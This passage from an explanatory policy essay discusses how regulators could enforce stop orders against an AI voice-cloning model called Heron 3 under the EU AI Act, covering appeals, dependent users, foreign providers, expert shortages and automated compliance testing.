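A regulator can limit the damage from a stop order by stopping one function instead of the whole model, and by having the order expire unless officials renew it with new evidence. The EU regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures, so the Commission would have to choose one. Britain's stop notices have another safeguard, since firms can sometimes claim compensation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, but it can also increase one, which gives providers a reason not to bring weak appeals.

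The order should normally stay in force during an appeal, because Heron 3 might otherwise copy thousands more voices. A judge could suspend the order if the provider is likely to win or if delaying enforcement would do little harm.

### Users who depend on the model

A company may have built its customer service around Heron 3, and a disabled person may use it to speak in their own recorded voice. Stopping the whole model would hurt both, although neither has done anything wrong. The regulator could ban copying other people's voices but let users who have proved their identity copy their own. If the provider cannot block one use without the other, the regulator could allow a short transition for users with a serious need.

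Users can prepare as well. Cornelißen advises developers to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and to practice switching to a second provider or a model they run themselves. Regulators could require such plans from hospitals and other essential services.

Letting the firm keep an older model online, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also helps. Officials should first check that the older model does not have the same fault.

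### Providers in other countries

According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Collecting a fine from a provider outside the EU can be difficult, as European regulators found with Clearview AI.

Most large AI providers have more to lose because they sell to European businesses through local offices, cloud companies and app stores. A regulator may be able to order the cloud companies and app stores to stop offering the model. The Kiwi Farms case suggests that the regulator should order them all to stop at once, though a harassment forum is a very different business. If a small foreign provider gives its model away, the regulator may still have no options except blocking access or seeking help from the provider's home government.

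That help may not come. Vergnolle writes that European regulators already face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less strictly. A detailed public record of failed tests would make it harder to dismiss an order as an attack on foreign companies, though it would not remove that pressure.

### Regulators with too few experts

Few regulators can match the technical staff of a large AI company. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that enforcement of the AI Act could be uneven, because so much of it depends on national authorities. One country might test a provider's products carefully while another hardly tests them.

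The Commission can hire outside experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, according to Cornelißen. But many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. Experts must also declare their interests.

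Checking whether a banned function has returned takes much less skill than judging whether a model is safe. A small team can prepare several hundred prompts, run them automatically and ask specialists to examine only the doubtful results. National authorities could share prompts and findings so a country with few experts would not have to start from nothing.

Better testing will not help if nobody acts on the results, as happened with China's automated air quality readings. For Heron 3, the regulator could name an official in advance who must respond to a confirmed test within a day, and give that official the authority to start the penalty.
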